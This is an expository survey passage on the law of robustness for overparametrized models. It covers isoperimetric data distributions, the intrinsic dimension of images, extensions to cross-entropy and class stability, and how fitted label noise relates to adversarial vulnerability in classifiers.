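The total weight and L can rank networks very differently. In the network of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj with one cap per training point, each neuron has an output weight of 10, input weights of length 1 and a threshold of 0.9, which gives it a weight of about 13.5. The total weight of the 10,000 neurons is about 135,000, more than a thousand times the minimum, yet L is at most 10 for any number of training points. The total weight adds up the slopes of all the neurons, even if they point in different directions or are never active at the same input, whereas L depends only on how the slopes combine at the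 steepest point. Conversely, Shmalo's theorem applies to a ReLU network with about n/d neurons even if its total weight is minimal, so the network's L must still be of order √d, up to logarithms.

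## Which data the law applies to

The dimension d appears in the law of robustness only because isoperimetry makes smooth functions nearly constant on most inputs. A smaller constant c in the definition of isoperimetry means a stronger effect. With c included, the lower bound on L is of order √(nd/(cp)), so the law depends on the ratio d/c. The law requires about nd parameters for a smooth fit if c stays near 1, but only about n if c grows in proportion to d.

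### Distributions with isoperimetry

The value of c depends on the units. It is 1 for a Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate. With variance 1 per coordinate, the inputs are √d times as long and c is of order d. The larger c doesn't change the result, because the same function has an L that is √d times smaller in the new units. The examples below use units in which inputs have length about 1.

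Bubeck and Sellke list several families of distributions with isoperimetry besides Gaussians, spheres and cubes. Adding a short, independent random vector to a Gaussian input preserves isoperimetry. A density proportional to e^(−V) also has isoperimetry if the second derivative of V in every direction is at least of order d. The Gaussian meets this condition, with V = d‖x‖²/2.

The family most relevant to real data is positively curved manifolds, which are smooth surfaces of any dimension N. Ricci curvature measures how strongly paths that start out parallel converge, as meridians leaving the equator converge at the pole. On the N-dimensional unit sphere, it equals N − 1. By a theorem of Gromov, a closed surface whose Ricci curvature is at least of order N everywhere satisfies isoperimetry with N in place of d. The law then uses N rather than the dimension of the surrounding space, which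 may be far higher.

Smooth transformations also preserve isoperimetry. Peter notes that applying a map with Lipschitz constant L₀ to the inputs increases c by a factor of at most L₀². Suppose an image generator turns 128 Gaussian numbers into a picture. If L₀ is 4, then c is at most 16 and the ratio d/c is at least 128/16 = 8, regardless of the number of pixels. If L₀ is 20, the guaranteed ratio is only 0.32, which is too small to be useful.

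### Distant clusters and mixtures

Two distant clusters are enough to destroy isoperimetry. Let half of the inputs come from a Gaussian cluster centred at +1 on the first coordinate axis and half from one centred at −1, in 1,000 dimensions. The function that returns the first coordinate, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, has L = 1 and an average of 0. Within a cluster, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so almost every input gives a value more than 1/2 away from the average. Isoperimetry would then require

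1 ≤ 2 exp(−d/(8c)),

which means that c is at least 0.18d. The ratio d/c cannot exceed about 5.5, however many dimensions the clusters have.

This function does little to fit noise, however. If the labels are coin flips, each cluster contains about as many +1 labels as −1 labels, but the function is almost constant within a cluster. Bubeck and Sellke's proof therefore measures deviations from each cluster's average. Within each cluster, c is 1, so the law keeps its factor of d.

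The remedy works only for a limited number of clusters, because a function's average on each cluster can still match the majority label there. If n coin-flip labels are split evenly among k clusters, the majority in each cluster typically exceeds the minority by about √(n/k). Over all k clusters this adds up to √(nk), or √(k/n) per training point. For n = 10,000, the resulting correlation with the labels is about 0.01 with two clusters and 0.1 with 100. With 10,000 clusters, each point has its own cluster and the function can fit every label.

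Bubeck and Sellke's formal condition on the number of components k is

10⁴ k log(8k/δ) ≤ nε²,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 1.2 million training images, an exact fit to coin-flip labels and δ = 0.05, it allows 15 components. Giving each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own component would already be too many. The factor of 10⁴ comes from a proof that does not try to optimise constants, and the true limit may be much higher.

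Their theorem also uses a single value of c for all components, which has to be the largest. Peter replaces it with the average, weighted by how often each component occurs. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs come from a Gaussian with c = 1 and 1 per cent from one that is ten times as wide, with c = 100. The average is 1.99, so the lower bound on L is about seven times higher than with c = 100.

In return, this extension requires the sample to contain the components in roughly typical proportions. Here, 36 training points are enough for that at δ = 0.05. The theorem's other condition, which is similar to Bubeck and Sellke's, requires far more. Given the input, the label must not depend on the component. The extension doesn't limit the model's size, so it covers models with close to nd parameters, where the law matters most.

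### Heavier tails

Isoperimetry requires large deviations to be as rare as they are for a Gaussian. Laplace distributions, whose density falls off like e^(−|u|/s), don't meet this requirement. If the d coordinates are independent Laplace variables with scale s = 1/√d, the first coordinate exceeds t in absolute value with probability exp(−√d t). Isoperimetry would require this probability to be at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2c)), but for any c, it exceeds that bound when t is large enough.

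Such data do satisfy the Poincaré inequality, by which the variance of a smooth function is at most c₀/d times its average squared gradient. This implies a weaker property called exponential concentration:

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−√d t / (√c L)).

The counting argument for exact fits then changes as follows. A fixed function matches an unfavourable label with probability of about exp(−√d/L), and n labels with probability of about exp(−n√d/L). A family with p parameters needs p to be at least of order n√d/L, so

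L ≥ n√d/p,

up to constants and logarithms. Bubeck and Sellke mention this weaker law. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, it stops restricting L at about 100,000 parameters, compared with 1,000,000 under isoperimetry.

Peter proved the original rate, √(nd/p), under exponential concentration, but only for models of limited size. The proof uses the fact that an average of many independent terms behaves almost like a Gaussian for moderate deviations, even if each term has an exponential tail. The heavy tails matter only for extreme deviations, but in a larger family of functions, some function is likely to deviate more extremely. The theorem therefore requires Q ≤ 61n, where Q is p times the logarithm from the grid argument, plus a small term for the failure probability.

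If that logarithm is 18, the condition allows p to be at most about 3.4n, which is far below nd. Within this range, with Q in place of p, the ratio of √(nd/Q) to n√d/Q is √(Q/n), which is at most √61, or about 8. This improvement is modest, and it does not establish that a smooth fit to heavy-tailed data requires nd parameters.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Peter constructs data with independent Laplace coordinates and a family of functions that each depend on a different coordinate. When Q is more than 2²⁸ times n, some function in the family almost certainly fits below the noise level with L of order εn√d/Q, as in the weaker law. The example needs a dimension exponential in n, and it is not known whether the same can happen in ordinary dimensions.

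Peter's theorem covers log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm. Examples include Gaussians, Laplace distributions and the uniform distribution on any convex body. If the variance in every direction is at most κ/d, a 2023 result by Klartag implies that c is at most of order κ log d. The logarithm is inside the square root, so for d = 3,072 it lowers the bound by a factor of about 2.8. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, if true, would remove this loss. The loss does not occur for products of one-dimensional log-concave distributions or for uniform distributions on ellipsoids.

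### Dependent samples

Training inputs are not always independent. In a time series or a recording of a robot's movements, each input resembles the previous one. Peter models this with a stationary Markov chain, in which the next input depends on the past only through the current one. An input becomes nearly independent of earlier ones after roughly 1/γ steps, where γ is the chain's pseudo-spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1. The chain's long-run distribution must satisfy isoperimetry, and the labels must be independent of one another once the inputs are fixed.

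Under these assumptions the lower bound on L has the same form as for independent data. Once the inputs are fixed, the noise in the labels is still independent, so the main step of the proof goes through. But the proof also needs every function in the grid to have typical fluctuations along the observed sequence, and a slowly changing sequence may visit an unrepresentative set of inputs. To rule this out for the whole grid at once, the theorem requires

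n ≥ 2,709 × Q / (ε√γ).

Even with γ = 1 and ε = 1, this restriction allows fewer than one parameter for every 10,000 training points. Fitting below the noise level requires Q > nε²/1,024, and both conditions can hold only if γ > 7ε². Since γ is at most 1, ε must be below 0.38, which excludes exact fits to coin-flip labels. The theorem shows that dependence need not change the rate, but it applies to no overparametrized model.

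### Arbitrary bounded data

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Distance can be measured in any norm, including the maximum norm. For families with p parameters of at most polynomial size, they prove that every fit below the noise level has

L ≥ (ε/32) × √(n/Q′),

where Q′ is again p times a logarithm, plus a small term. This is of order ε√(n/p), without the factor √d.

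In place of isoperimetry, the proof uses the inequality

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2D²L²)),

where D is the diameter of the input space. This holds for every distribution because a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most LD over the whole space. It contains no further information, since the right-hand side exceeds 1 for every t up to LD.

The resulting bound adds little to the number of parameters that fitting already requires. In Peter's version of that count, a fit below the noise level needs Q to be at least nε²/1,024. At that size, the formula of Wu and colleagues gives a lower bound on L of about 1, and the bound is smaller for larger models. An exact fit to labels of +1 and −1 in a ball of diameter 2 already needs L to be at least 1.

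Wu and colleagues present the bound as proving Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's conjecture when the weights are polynomially bounded. But the conjecture divides by the number of neurons m, not the number of parameters p. A network with d = 100 and m = 100 has about 10,000 parameters, so for n = 10,000 the conjecture gives √(n/m) = 10, whereas √(n/p) is about 1.

They also infer that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on some distributions, so d times as many are not always necessary. The bound is compatible with this but, as a lower bound, it cannot show that n parameters are enough. It does show that the extra factor of d needs some assumption about how the data are spread out.

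### When no model is large enough

Wu and colleagues' other theorem gives a lower bound on L of order εn^(1/d) for every function that fits below the noise level, regardless of how many parameters the model has. The bound holds because a bounded region has room for only so many points that are far apart.

The argument is short for exact fits to coin-flip labels. Suppose M points in a ball of radius 1 are all at least s apart. Balls of radius s/2 around them do not overlap, and they all lie within a ball of radius 1 + s/2. Comparing volumes gives

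M ≤ (1 + 2/s)^d.

Now choose s so that the right-hand side equals n/2. As long as more than n/2 training points remain, two of them must be less than s apart. Remove that pair and repeat. This produces at least n/4 separate close pairs, and each has different labels with probability 1/2. It is therefore almost certain that some pair less than s apart has the labels +1 and −1. A function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance, so L is greater than 2/s, which is

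(n/2)^(1/d) − 1.

With 10,000 points, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L is about 70 in two dimensions, 1.3 in ten and 0.09 in a hundred. Raising the bound to 5 takes about 121 million points in ten dimensions and about 10⁷⁸ in a hundred.

For approximate fits, Wu and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which is at most of order L/n^(1/d) for the family of all functions with Lipschitz constant L in three or more dimensions. A fit below the noise level needs a complexity of at least order ε, so L must be at least of order εn^(1/d). The constants are large, so the guaranteed value of L is less than εn^(1/d)/768. The rate is the best possible, because some function fits all the training points with an L of at most 2n^(1/d) when they are spread out evenly.

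Whether a larger model can help therefore depends on how n compares with d. If n is a fixed power of d, n^(1/d) approaches 1 as d grows. For example, a million points in 100 dimensions give 1.15. Crowding is then no obstacle, and a large enough model may fit the data smoothly. If n grows faster than any exponential in d, n^(1/d) grows without limit and no number of parameters keeps L bounded.

Wu and colleagues call this the curse of big data, and suggest using fewer training examples or adding coordinates to spread the data out. If the added coordinates are computed from the image, the whole procedure is still a function of the image, so the same lower bound applies and the steepness moves into the calculation of the new coordinates.

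Using less data can also increase error. The same paper proves that, for some distributions, any learning method that returns functions with a bounded L needs a number of examples exponential in d. With d = 10 and L = 2, training on fewer than about 537 million examples leaves the expected squared error at least 1/4 above the noise level on the worst distribution. Real images are unlikely to be that unfavourable, but the result rules out a general recommendation to keep data sets small.

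### The effective dimension of images

For photographs, the number of pixels is a poor guide to d. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours, and almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a photograph. Bubeck and Sellke hope that if images lie near a surface of much lower dimension, the law holds with that dimension in place of the pixel count. They have proved this for sufficiently curved surfaces, but it is unknown whether photographs form such a surface.

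*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the dimension of several image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of dimension m, the number of data points within a small distance r of a point grows like r^m. Doubling r gives four times as many neighbours if m is 2, but about a thousand times as many if m is 10. In high dimensions, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore at almost the same distance from it.

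Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate of m is

1 / (average of log(T_k/T_j)),

where the average runs over all images and over j from 1 to k − 1. If k is 2 and the second neighbour is typically 5 per cent further away than the first, the average is about 0.05 and the estimate is about 20. A larger k makes the estimate less variable but biases it upwards.

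| Data set | Numbers per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

These are the sources of the usual figures of slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. The method assumes that the images are independent samples from a smooth surface and that their density is constant within each small neighbourhood. No one can check either assumption directly for photographs, so Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial images from BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image. When they fixed all but ten of these numbers, the dimension of the images could be at most 10, and the estimates settled close to 10.

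Other choices also affect the estimates, which were only about 15 to 22 for pairs of ImageNet classes with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A related method, TwoNN, uses only the distances to the first and second neighbours. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) reports results with both methods but prefers the one above for images, because Pope and colleagues found it more reliable.

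There is some evidence that the lower number is the one that matters for learning. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two dog breeds in pictures generated by BigGAN. The networks needed more examples when more of BigGAN's random inputs were free to vary, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made little difference. The experiment measured ordinary test error, so it does not show that the same number governs robustness.

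If the estimates are right, isoperimetry constrains real images much less than the pixel count suggests. With c = 1, it stops limiting deviations of size 1 once L reaches √(d/(2 log 2)), which is about 24 for d = 784 but only about 3 for d = 12. Crowding is not yet severe, though. The packing formula gives a rough lower bound on L of 1.4 for 60,000 images in 12 dimensions and 0.4 for 1.2 million images in 43 dimensions.

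Bubeck and Sellke add a caveat about scale. Take the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius r in d dimensions. Stretching the sphere to radius 1 divides the Lipschitz constant of any function on it by 1/r, so L becomes rL, and the exponent in the isoperimetry inequality becomes

−dt² / (2cr²L²).

The small sphere thus behaves like a sphere of radius 1 in d/r² dimensions. If images of one kind form a cluster with 40 dimensions and a radius of 0.5, the dimension that matters for the law is 160. If the radius is 0.1, it is 4,000.

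The neighbour-distance method cannot detect this effect because it uses only ratios of distances. Shrinking a cluster to a tenth of its size leaves the estimate unchanged but multiplies the dimension relevant to the law by 100. Getting ImageNet's effective dimension from an estimate of 40 therefore also requires measuring how widely each cluster of images is spread. The model size that the law predicts for a real data set is uncertain by the same factor as the effective dimension.

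## From smooth regression to classifiers with discrete outputs

The law of robustness is about regression, where a function has to come close to numerical labels, while adversarial examples concern a model's decisions. Bubeck and Sellke chose squared error because Lipschitz constants suit regression much better than classification, and they left open which other measures of smoothness trade off against model size.

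A classifier's decision depends only on the sign of its score, so multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes the Lipschitz constant L but no decision. If a function fits coin-flip labels exactly, multiplying its output by 0.01 divides L by 100 and raises the squared error to 0.99², or about 0.98, which is 0.02 below the noise level of 1. The law's lower bound on L is proportional to this gap ε, so it shrinks along with L.

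The original law still limits the distance around training points within which a classifier's Lipschitz constant guarantees its answers. Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L, and at every training point they have the right sign and a size of at least s. The guaranteed distance is then s/L. Dividing the scores by s and clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 gives an exact fit with a Lipschitz constant of at most L/s. For coin-flip labels, L/s must be at least of order √(nd/p), so s/L is at most of order √(p/(nd)). The actual distances to the decision boundary can be much longer. The original theorem also does not cover cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise, often over many classes.

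### Cross-entropy

Bubeck and Sellke sketched an extension of their result to other losses using Rademacher complexity, but one step holds only for a single output, not for a list of class scores. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) avoids that step by generalising the original proof.

Bregman divergences are losses built from a convex function φ. To find the loss for a prediction ŷ and a label y, draw the tangent to φ at ŷ and measure how far φ lies above it at y:

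D(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − ∇φ(ŷ)·(y − ŷ).

If φ(y) = y², the loss is the squared error (y − ŷ)². With K classes, the label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and the prediction is a list of K probabilities. If φ is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

All these losses have the same best predictor, the average label g(x) at each input, and they are essentially the only losses with this property. Each loss therefore has a noise level, the expected loss of g, that depends only on the data. For cross-entropy, it is the entropy of the label given the input. If 5 per cent of two-class labels are wrong, the noise level is about 0.199. A network that gives a probability of 0.99 to every training label, including the wrong ones, has a loss of 0.010, which is about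 0.19 below the noise level.

The proof splits the loss at each training point into a variance, a bias and a cross term:

D(y, f) = D(y, g) + D(g, f) − (y − g)·(∇φ(f) − ∇φ(g)).

The first term averages to the noise level, and the second is never negative. A fit below the noise level therefore requires the noise y − g to correlate with ∇φ(f). For squared error, ∇φ(f) is 2f, which gives the correlation in Bubeck and Sellke's proof. For other losses, ∇φ(f) is a Lipschitz function of the input as long as ∇φ is Lipschitz on the range of the predictions, so isoperimetry and the grid argument still apply.

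With cross-entropy, ∇φ contains the logarithm of the predicted probability, and the logarithm is arbitrarily steep near zero. Das and colleagues therefore assume that the scores lie between −M and M before softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Bounding the steepness of the probabilities would still weaken the result by a factor of Ke^(2M), about 220,000 for ten classes and M = 5. Bounding the steepness of the scores avoids this, because the logarithm of a probability is the score minus a term common to all classes. This gives a lower bound of order (ε/K)√(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors, on the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

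The theorem also requires every class to have at least some fixed positive probability at every input. Uniform label noise meets this condition. If a random class replaces 5 per cent of the labels in a ten-class data set, every class has a probability of at least 0.005. The condition fails if people sometimes label cats as dogs but never as airplanes. The required number of training examples grows as the cube of the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that factor alone is a billion, while the data set has 1.2 million photographs.

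Even where the theorem applies, it constrains only L. The bound depends only logarithmically on the range M, so a network with a large L may have equally large margins.

### The number of classes

Peter obtained a weaker dependence on K for squared error. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of K outputs, and let L₁, …, L_K be the constants of the individual outputs. Peter's lower bound for scalar functions carries over, with no factor of K, to the combined constant

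√(L₁² + … + L_K²).

The required number of examples doesn't depend on K either, but the combined constant can be up to √K times as large as L. For example, a function that returns the first K of its inputs unchanged has L = 1, and each output has a constant of 1, so the combined constant is √K. The bound on L itself is therefore weaker by a factor of √K, compared with a factor of K in the theorem of Das and colleagues.

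Since the bound on L is proportional to 1/√p, weakening it by a factor of √K lowers the number of parameters that a smooth fit provably needs by a factor of K, from about nd to about nd/K. With ten classes and d = 3,072, that is still about 307 parameters per training point. With 1,000 classes and an effective dimension of 43, it is less than one, so the bound doesn't raise the number of parameters above what fitting already requires.

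It is not known whether this loss is real or a weakness of the proof. Peter shows that it disappears if the noise is independent of the input. With class labels, however, the noise is independent of the input only if the labels are unrelated to the inputs, as in experiments with random labels. If 95 per cent of labels are right, the noise in the airplane entry for a photograph of an airplane is either +0.05 or −0.95. For a photograph of a cat, those values appear in the cat entry, so the noise distribution depends on the class. Shmalo's separate result for two-layer networks with several outputs treats each output on its own.

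### Class stability and the signed distance

Von Berg and colleagues work with the decisions instead of the scores. For a classifier f that answers +1 or −1, let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that gets the other answer. Class stability is the average of this distance over the data distribution:

S(f) = E h(x).

Rescaling the scores does not affect S. S is also defined without a Lipschitz constant, so it applies to networks built from step functions. A single steep place can make L enormous, whereas S is small only if many inputs lie near a decision boundary. S is therefore a better measure of how fragile a classifier typically is. But S is an average, so a stability of 0.5 could mean that half the inputs are 0.01 from the boundary and the other half 0.99. S also does not depend on whether the answers are right, so a network that gives the same wrong answer over a wide region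 is very stable there.

Isoperimetry concerns Lipschitz functions, but a classifier jumps between −1 and +1. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replace f with the score that Béthune and colleagues used, the signed distance to the boundary. This function D(x) equals h(x) where the answer is +1 and −h(x) where it is −1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. To see why, take two inputs at distance r. If they get the same answer, their distances to the region with the other answer differ by at most r. If they get different answers, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most r. (If that line leaves the input space, each distance is still at most r, so the constant is at most 2.)

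Taking the sign of D brings back the jump. The proof replaces the jump with a ramp that rises from −1 at D = −S/2 to +1 at D = S/2. The resulting function has a Lipschitz constant of 2/S and agrees with f at every input at least S/2 from the boundary. Inputs closer than that are rare. Since h has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an average of S, isoperimetry implies that h is below S/2 with probability at most

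2 exp(−dS²/(8c)).

The argument then continues as in the reading of the law as a generalisation bound. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in a finite family, and let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any of them achieves. If all the classifiers have a stability of at least S, their ability to match random labels is of order (1/S)√(p/(nd)). When this is small, their training error is close to their error on new data, so it cannot fall far below R*. For p ≥ n, von Berg and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, every classifier in the family with a training error of at most R* − ε has

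S < max{ (C/ε)√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) log(2C/ε)) },

where C is a constant. The first term dominates once p is large enough compared with n, so the limit on stability is of order √(p/(nd)). With n = 10,000 and d = 100, and leaving out constants, this is 0.1 for p = 10,000, 0.2 for p = 40,000 and 1 for p = 1,000,000. These values are the reciprocals of the lower bounds on L in the original law.

This version of the theorem assumes that the input space is connected and that the region classified as +1 includes its own boundary. Without these conditions, von Berg and colleagues prove a weaker limit of order p/(n√d). Their proof restricts f to inputs far from the boundary, where it is Lipschitz, and extends this restriction to a Lipschitz function on the whole space. Controlling the remaining inputs adds a factor of √(p/n). In the example, the weaker limit reaches 1 at about 100,000 parameters instead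 of 1,000,000. For more than two classes, the proof compares each class with all the others, which adds a factor of at most the number of classes.

### When both answers are common

Isoperimetry also limits class stability, whatever the size of the model. Since D has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its value at most inputs is within about √(c/d) of its average. If the classifier gives both answers often, D is often positive and often negative, so its average must be close to zero. The typical distance to the boundary is then also about √(c/d).

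If each answer covers half of the inputs, this argument gives S ≤ 4.2√(c/d), or 0.42 for d = 100 and c = 1. A hyperplane through the centre of a 100-dimensional Gaussian has a stability of only 0.08. When p is at least n, the law's limit on S is at least of order √(c/d). For balanced decisions on a single isoperimetric distribution, the law therefore tightens the first bound by at most a constant factor, and no number of parameters can raise S to 1.

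The law is more informative about a classifier that gives almost all inputs the same answer. For example, a classifier could answer +1 everywhere except in small regions around the training points labelled −1. Storing these regions takes up to about nd numbers, and a typical new input is far from all of them. The law implies that a family with p close to n cannot contain a classifier that is this stable and also fits the noise.

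Real data may resemble this case if each class forms its own cluster. The classifier would then label almost every photograph of a cat "cat", except in small regions around mislabelled examples. Covering such data requires a version of the theorem for mixtures, and von Berg and colleagues remark that their framework extends to mixtures.

They also suggest that the result could help explain why large language models generalise. But, like the original law, this theorem does not apply to those that train on each piece of text only once.

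### Families with real-valued parameters

The restriction to finite families is fairly mild. A network with a million weights stored as 32-bit numbers has at most 2^(32,000,000) settings, so p is at most about 22 million. For real-valued parameters, the proof needs a grid, but two networks with almost the same parameters can make opposite decisions.

Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the scores w tanh(x). For w = 0.001 and w = −0.001, the scores never differ by more than 0.002, but the decisions differ at every x except 0. Both classifiers can have high class stability because each has only one boundary point. Requiring high stability therefore doesn't prevent classifiers with nearly equal scores from making different decisions.

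It helps to require scores that are typically far from zero. If most scores have a size of about 0.5, a parameter change that moves every score by at most 0.01 reverses few decisions. To remove the effect of scale, von Berg and colleagues divide the average size of the scores by the Lipschitz constant L of the score function g. They call the result normalized co-stability:

E|g(x)| / L.

For families with p real parameters, this quantity is at most of order √(p/(nd)), up to a logarithmic factor that depends on the range of the parameters.

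Because |g(x)|/L is at most the distance from x to the boundary, normalized co-stability is at most class stability. The two are equal if g is the signed distance function. If g is a steep ramp halfway between two points, normalized co-stability can be a hundred times smaller than class stability. The theorem for real parameters therefore limits the average distance to the boundary that L can guarantee, but it does not rule out a small network with steep scores and a distant decision boundary.

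### Stability measured in trained networks

To see whether stability grows with model size, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until it classified at least 99 per cent of the training images correctly. They excluded one configuration, with eight layers of width 128 on CIFAR-10, because it had not reached that level after 400 passes through the data.

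For each test image, the researchers ran several attacks with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.0 and recorded the shortest one that changed the answer. They averaged these lengths to estimate class stability, which generally rose with width and then levelled off. In the fully connected networks, the average margin divided by an estimate of L behaved similarly. Both measures followed test accuracy much more closely than the norms of the weights did. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks that used step functions instead of ReLU.

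Eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception because their stability at first fell as width increased. Narrow networks had needed up to seven passes to reach 99 per cent training accuracy, while the widest needed two, and further training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the margins. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose over the whole range of widths. Stopping at equal training accuracy therefore does not remove the effect of training time.

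Von Berg and colleagues argue that the plateau occurs because the best possible classifier has finite stability, which other classifiers can exceed only by losing accuracy. This explanation is doubtful for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, whose test accuracy was only about 50 per cent. They reply that the same reasoning applies to the best classifier such networks can represent, but the experiments do not show that the trained networks were close to it. In addition, about half of the distances in these averages are for images the network misclassified.

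The measurement may also contribute to the plateau. The attacks failed on up to a tenth of the images, mostly with the largest networks, and each failure counted as a distance of 2.0. Von Berg and colleagues therefore describe their averages as conservative lower bounds. But a successful attack may overestimate the distance by missing a shorter perturbation, so the averages could be too low or too high.

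Another experiment used Gaussian data in 784 dimensions. At low variance, stability rose with width and levelled off, but at high variance it fell for the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to weaker isoperimetry. However, raising the variance of a Gaussian only scales all distances and the theoretical limit on S by the same factor. The difference is more likely to come from training or from the way the attacks measure distance.

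None of these experiments tests the rate √(p/(nd)). The theorem gives an upper limit on stability, so it would hold even if stability never rose. By a rough count, the four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 had between 0.44 and 18.9 million parameters. Over that range the limit rises by a factor of about 6.5 without leveling off, so something else must have held stability down in the widest networks. Within each image collection, only network size varied, while n and d stayed fixed. A direct test would vary p, n and d and look for the most stable classifier that fits the data at each size, not just the one that ordinary training finds.

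## Robust fitting, label noise and robust test error

The law of robustness concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits its training data. Users of a classifier care more about its robust accuracy, the share of new inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Many theorems instead concern robust fitting, where a function gives the correct label throughout a ball of some radius around every training point. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error an open problem.

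If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits labels of ±1 exactly, it also fits them robustly, up to a distance of 1/L from every training point. A robust fit need not be Lipschitz, since a score that jumps between two points can fit both of them robustly. Neither property guarantees robust accuracy, because the function with one bump per training point has both but predicts no class for a typical new input. A classifier can also be robustly accurate without fitting its training data. If 5 per cent of the training labels are wrong, a classifier that ignores them fails to fit 5 per cent of the training set, but it may still classify every new input correctly by a wide margin.

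### Why the law needs noise

Without label noise, a small model can fit its data perfectly and smoothly. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and the label is the first coordinate. A linear function has 100 parameters, and the one that returns the first coordinate fits any number of training points exactly with L = 1. For n = 10,000, the law's lower bound on L would be √(nd/p) = 100, so the law would be false. Label noise excludes such cases because no simple rule predicts the noise.

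The noise level σ² is hard to determine in real data. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate it with the part of the task that good models still get wrong, which for MNIST is a couple of per cent. They believe some version of the law might hold without noise. Such a law would have to account for the learning algorithm, since a small smooth solution may exist but be hard to find.

The law applies only to models that fit some of the label noise. A model that outputs the average label at each input fits none of it, so the law sets no lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, whatever the model's size. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could keep a smaller model smooth.

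They regard experiments on robust overfitting by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) as confirmation. As adversarial training continues, the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling, but after some point performance on perturbed test images gets worse. Stopping early avoids this decline. The gap between training and test performance was about 50 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues.

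Robust overfitting is consistent with the law but is weak evidence for it. Early stopping would also help if the network were overfitting correctly labelled images, and a drop in robust test accuracy is not enough to tell whether the Lipschitz constant rose because the network fitted noise.

### Fitted noise as a cause of vulnerability

There is a more direct link between noise and adversarial examples. If a network has learned to call one particular photograph of a cat "dog", an attacker can turn any sufficiently similar cat photograph into that one. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues made this into a theorem. In its simplest case, K balls of radius r hold equal shares of the data, each ball contains inputs of only one class, and every training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples satisfies

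n ≥ (K/η) × log(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a mislabelled training point. Two points in the same ball are at most 2r apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by 2r can produce a wrong answer at every input. For 100 balls, 5 per cent noise and δ = 0.05, about 15,200 examples are enough.

This holds for every classifier that fits the training labels, however large or smooth it is. Extra parameters cannot help when the training data are so dense that every input is close to a mislabeled example.

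Photographs probably do not form such balls. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removed that assumption. Let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover the region where the data lie. If n is at least (8N/η) log(2N/δ), every classifier that fits the labels is vulnerable to perturbations of size r on at least a quarter of inputs. But N usually grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, covering all possible images takes more than 10⁵⁰⁰ balls, and the experiments used 50,000 training images.

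Real digits occupy only a small part of that space, so a low effective dimension might close the gap. Paleka and Sanyal checked this using results for DenseNet-121, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Random noise in 70 per cent of the labels made 80 per cent of test images vulnerable to perturbations of size 0.001. With noise in 10 per cent of the labels, the same share was vulnerable at size 0.004. For data with k dimensions, the theorem implies that a fourfold larger perturbation offsets a sevenfold lower noise rate if 4^k ≈ 7, so k would have to be about 1.4. Pope and colleagues estimated that the same images have between 13 and 26 dimensions. Fitted noise therefore does much more damage in trained networks than a theorem about all possible classifiers can explain.

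A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that on a sphere of high dimension d, some classifier fits about 1.01^d noisy labels while almost no new input is vulnerable to perturbations shorter than 1/4. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 21,000 labels. The classifier can confine each wrong label to a small region, and new inputs almost never fall near these regions. Fitting noise therefore need not be harmful in high dimensions, and the damage in practice must depend partly on which of the many possible fits a network and its training method tend to produce.

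*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also links adversarial vulnerability to the way models fit noise. It shows that when models fit noisy labels and still predict well on ordinary test data, their error under attack can grow without limit, even if the true function has a bounded Lipschitz constant.

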